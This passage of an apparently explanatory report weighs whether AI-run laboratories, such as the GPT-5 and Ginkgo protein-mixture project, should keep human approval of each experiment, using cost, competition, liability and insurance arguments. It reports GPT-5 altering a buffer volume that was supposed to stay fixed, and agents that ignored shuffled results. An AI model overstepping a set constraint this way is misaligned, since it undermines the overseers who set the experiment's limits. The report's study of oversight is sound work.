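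| Running | Robots mixed, incubated and measured the plates | Wrote the robots' protocols and ran follow-up tests in tubes by hand |
| Repairing | GPT-5's notebook entries flagged large differences between identical reactions | Reformulated stock solutions and improved the DNA and cell extract |

The $422 figure comes from reactions that people ran by hand in tubes. Reactions in tubes get more oxygen than those in the robots' small wells and usually make more protein. The same mixture made 3.04 grams of protein per litre in tubes but 0.29 in the wells, where the benchmark mixture made an estimated 0.25.

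Much of the saving also seems to come from choices people made. Cell extract and DNA accounted for more than 90% of the benchmark's cost. The new mixtures contained 25% extract instead of 30%, and about 40% less DNA. Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' protocols, which put the same amounts of both into every well, so GPT-5 apparently didn't choose those amounts. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the reductions in extract and DNA account for between two-fifths and half of the saving per gram. The rest came from a higher yield and cheaper additives.

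Results improved sharply in the fourth round, when the staff introduced better DNA and extract and GPT-5 gained internet access, data-analysis tools and the benchmark paper. Nobody ran the round with any of these changes left out, so GPT-5's share of the improvement is unknown.

Smith and colleagues provide evidence on how often a model's designs are faulty. Of the 480 plates that GPT-5 designed over six rounds, two had fundamental flaws that the team discovered only after running the plates. In one, the model changed a buffer volume that was supposed to stay fixed, to make room for other reagents. In the other, its code divided by a million instead of a thousand when converting units, and every well received only two sugars.

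Suppose a reviewer at $120 an hour had spent five minutes on each plate, without delaying any of them. The reviews would have cost $4,800. Even if she had caught both flaws, the reviews would have saved money only if a ruined plate cost more than $2,400. The reaction mixture for a whole plate costs about $13 at the benchmark's price per litre, excluding the plate itself and machine time. After the first flaw, the team added a rule to the validation program that will catch that mistake every time at almost no cost.

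The count of two flaws includes only those the validation program missed. The team asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as needed because some would fail validation, so a laboratory without such a program should expect more faulty plates. The count also leaves out designs that were valid but uninformative, which a good reviewer might have replaced.

### The case for removing routine approval

A scientist who works 40 hours a week is away for the other 128, which at $457 an hour is about $58,500 of equipment time. Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery*, want laboratories to run more experiments per unit of time, get more information from each one and turn data into knowledge more efficiently. They recommend reducing idle time as one way to run more experiments. King argues that science must become much more productive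 to deal with problems such as climate change and antimicrobial resistance, and that AI is the only feasible way to do so. If he is right, slow experiments also harm people outside the laboratory.

Supporters of approval can reply that labs can keep it and still run experiments at night. Paying reviewers $120 an hour to cover the other 128 hours of the week would cost about $15,400, roughly a quarter of the value of the equipment time. Approving a whole campaign at once would cost even less.

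Models can also produce more proposals than people can read. GPT-5 wrote so many notebook entries and suggested so many reagents that Smith and colleagues asked it to rank its own suggestions. Reviewing each of the 36,000 mixtures for one minute would have taken 600 hours. But the project used 480 plates, fewer than three a day on average, which one person could have reviewed. Waiting four hours for approval of each of the six rounds would have added only 24 hours to the six-month project.

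As models improve, a reviewer also has less to add. The enzyme-engineering review describes an automated platform whose hit rate rose from about 60% to 70% over three rounds. At a hit rate of 65%, even a perfect reviewer could only raise the share of hits to 100%, a factor of 1.54.

Competition can make a delay cost much more than the idle equipment time alone. In an invented example, a discovery is worth $50 million to whoever makes it first, and a rival is equally likely to make it on any day of the coming year. If approvals delay the laboratory by ten days during that year, the rival has a 2.7% chance of making the discovery in those ten days, so the delay costs about $1.4 million on average. Ten days of idle equipment would cost only $110,000.

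Moving first is worth less if the result turns out to be wrong. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* quotes Gerbrand Ceder on the new laboratories: "I don't think people know what's about to hit them." But it also warns that speed is not the same as reliability, citing the A-Lab's corrected claims as an example.

Hur and Lee (2026) observe in *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* that self-driving laboratories have automated bench work, while a person still decides whether a proposed design is feasible, useful and informative. They argue that in an agentic laboratory, the AI agent must make that decision itself. Their planned agent would draw candidates from domain knowledge, rank them using past results and remove any that the equipment couldn't run. It would also choose how to measure each sample. For a metal part, it might predict strength from a quick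 hardness test and request a slower strength test only when the prediction was uncertain.

The claim that the agent "must" decide is close to a definition, since a laboratory where people judge the designs isn't agentic in this sense. Whether an agentic laboratory would discover more is a separate question, and Hur and Lee report no results on it. They plan to compare their agent with human-guided design on the same number of experiments, which would provide some of the missing evidence.

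Hur and Lee also cite a reason for caution, which is Gupta and colleagues' finding that language-model agents, including BioDiscoveryAgent, often chose the same experiments even when the results they were supposed to learn from had been shuffled. An agent that ignores its results can't choose its next design well, so Hur and Lee want to pass the results through a surrogate model and a separate feasibility check rather than depend on the language model alone. They add that in slow, high-value research the physical experiment now takes far longer than the agent's reasoning. A few hours of human review add little delay in such research, so there is less reason to remove it.

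### The case for keeping it

Approval is easiest to defend where one mistake can destroy an instrument, use up a scarce sample or hurt someone. King, who supports automation, warns that AI scientists could "automate error" and connect scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions. He thinks people are still better at understanding experiments in practice, taking moral responsibility and recognising which questions are important.

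Supporters of automation can answer that a person who approves a plan doesn't see what goes wrong later. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026), a preprint, lists silent failures, drift, contamination and sample mix-ups among the problems of biological experiments. Most of these arise during the work, so sensors, control samples and someone who reads the results would catch more of them than prior approval would. The preprint also mentions protocols with ambiguous intentions, which a reviewer could clarify before the run.

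Another reason to involve people is that a model can meet a weak objective without producing what the laboratory wanted. The GPT-5 project optimised the cost of one fluorescent protein. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the best mixtures on twelve other proteins, only six appeared clearly in a standard gel test. A customer who wanted a cheap mixture for many proteins would have needed a different objective. Reviewing the objective before the first round could have revealed this, but approving individual plates probably would not have, since each plate served the stated goal.

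Liability gives an owner a reason to keep a named person in charge, since software can't compensate anyone. But a signature is weak evidence of care if the reviewer approved 200 proposals in ten minutes. A laboratory may be able to offer better evidence with one well-documented approval of the whole campaign and tested safety limits.

Insurance can weaken or strengthen the owner's reason to keep approval. If an insurer would pay $4.5 million of a $5 million fire, the owner stands to lose only $500,000, and the chance that review prevents the fire must be 0.4%, rather than 0.04%, for the owner to break even. An insurer could restore the incentive by requiring approval for hazardous work or charging more without it. If dropping approval raised the premium by $100,000 a year, a laboratory running 2,000 experiments a year would pay an extra $50 for each. Before changing its rules, the owner should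 check whether the policy covers unattended work and experiments that no person has approved. The owner should also count harm to staff or neighbours, even if someone else would pay for it.

The Scientist AI proposal gives a further argument for keeping approval. In its cycle, people carry out the experiments and can refuse to do so, so an owner who installs robots and drops approval in the same year removes two human checks. Defenders of automation can point to the proposal's guardrail, but a laboratory would need to test that guardrail on the laboratory's own hazards before relying on it.

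### Evidence of what laboratories and companies have done

Companies are investing in unattended laboratories. MGI Tech (2026), which makes laboratory automation, says it set up a subsidiary called Genoria AI in April 2026 and is working towards "7×24 unattended intelligent laboratories". It reports that its agent scored 52% on a test of questions about laboratory protocols, compared with 54% for human experts and 43.5% for a general-purpose model. These are a seller's claims about its own product. They show where the company is putting its effort, but not that any customer has stopped approving experiments.

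R&D World reports that Ginkgo already sells the improved reaction mixture from the GPT-5 work through its reagent store. Those sales give the company a commercial reason to run more such campaigns, though customers may not care who approved the experiments behind the mixture.

Saving reviewers' wages looks like a weaker motive for dropping approval. Smith and colleagues say that reagents and consumables, not staff, account for most of the cost of experiments in autonomous laboratories. If so, removing a reviewer saves little unless she keeps equipment waiting, and a reviewer who prevents wasted runs may save more than her wages.

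The GPT-5 and AutoDNA teams both describe systems they designed to run without human approval of each experiment, so neither project shows a laboratory giving up sign-off under pressure. The GPT-5 team did drop and later replace a different check. In the first three rounds, a second language model, acting as a senior scientist, scored the valid designs. The team chose among valid designs at random in the next two rounds and used a scoring guide written by human experts in the last.

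Costs kept falling in the rounds without scores, and some of the best mixtures came from designs that had scored poorly. Smith and colleagues couldn't establish whether the first scoring method helped. These results are a reason not to assume that every kind of review improves selection, but the reviewer was a language model, and the materials and tools changed between rounds.

The effects of competition, liability and insurance described above are inferred from incentives. Stronger evidence would be a record of when a laboratory changed its approval rules, with its equipment use and losses before and after the change. Other examples would be an insurance policy that charges more for unapproved experiments, a customer contract that requires a named approver, or a government programme that rewards laboratories for the hours they run without staff.

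An owner can produce some of this evidence by dropping approval for low-risk work for a year, after deciding what would justify restoring it. If the laboratory used to lose four hours a day to approval, the change saves at most about $690,000 a year, including the reviewer's time. The laboratory would record every loss, and someone who doesn't know the running total would judge whether a reviewer would probably have prevented it. If the losses judged preventable exceed the saving, the owner should restore approval. Experiments that could cause a rare disaster should stay out of the trial, because a year is too short to measure that risk.
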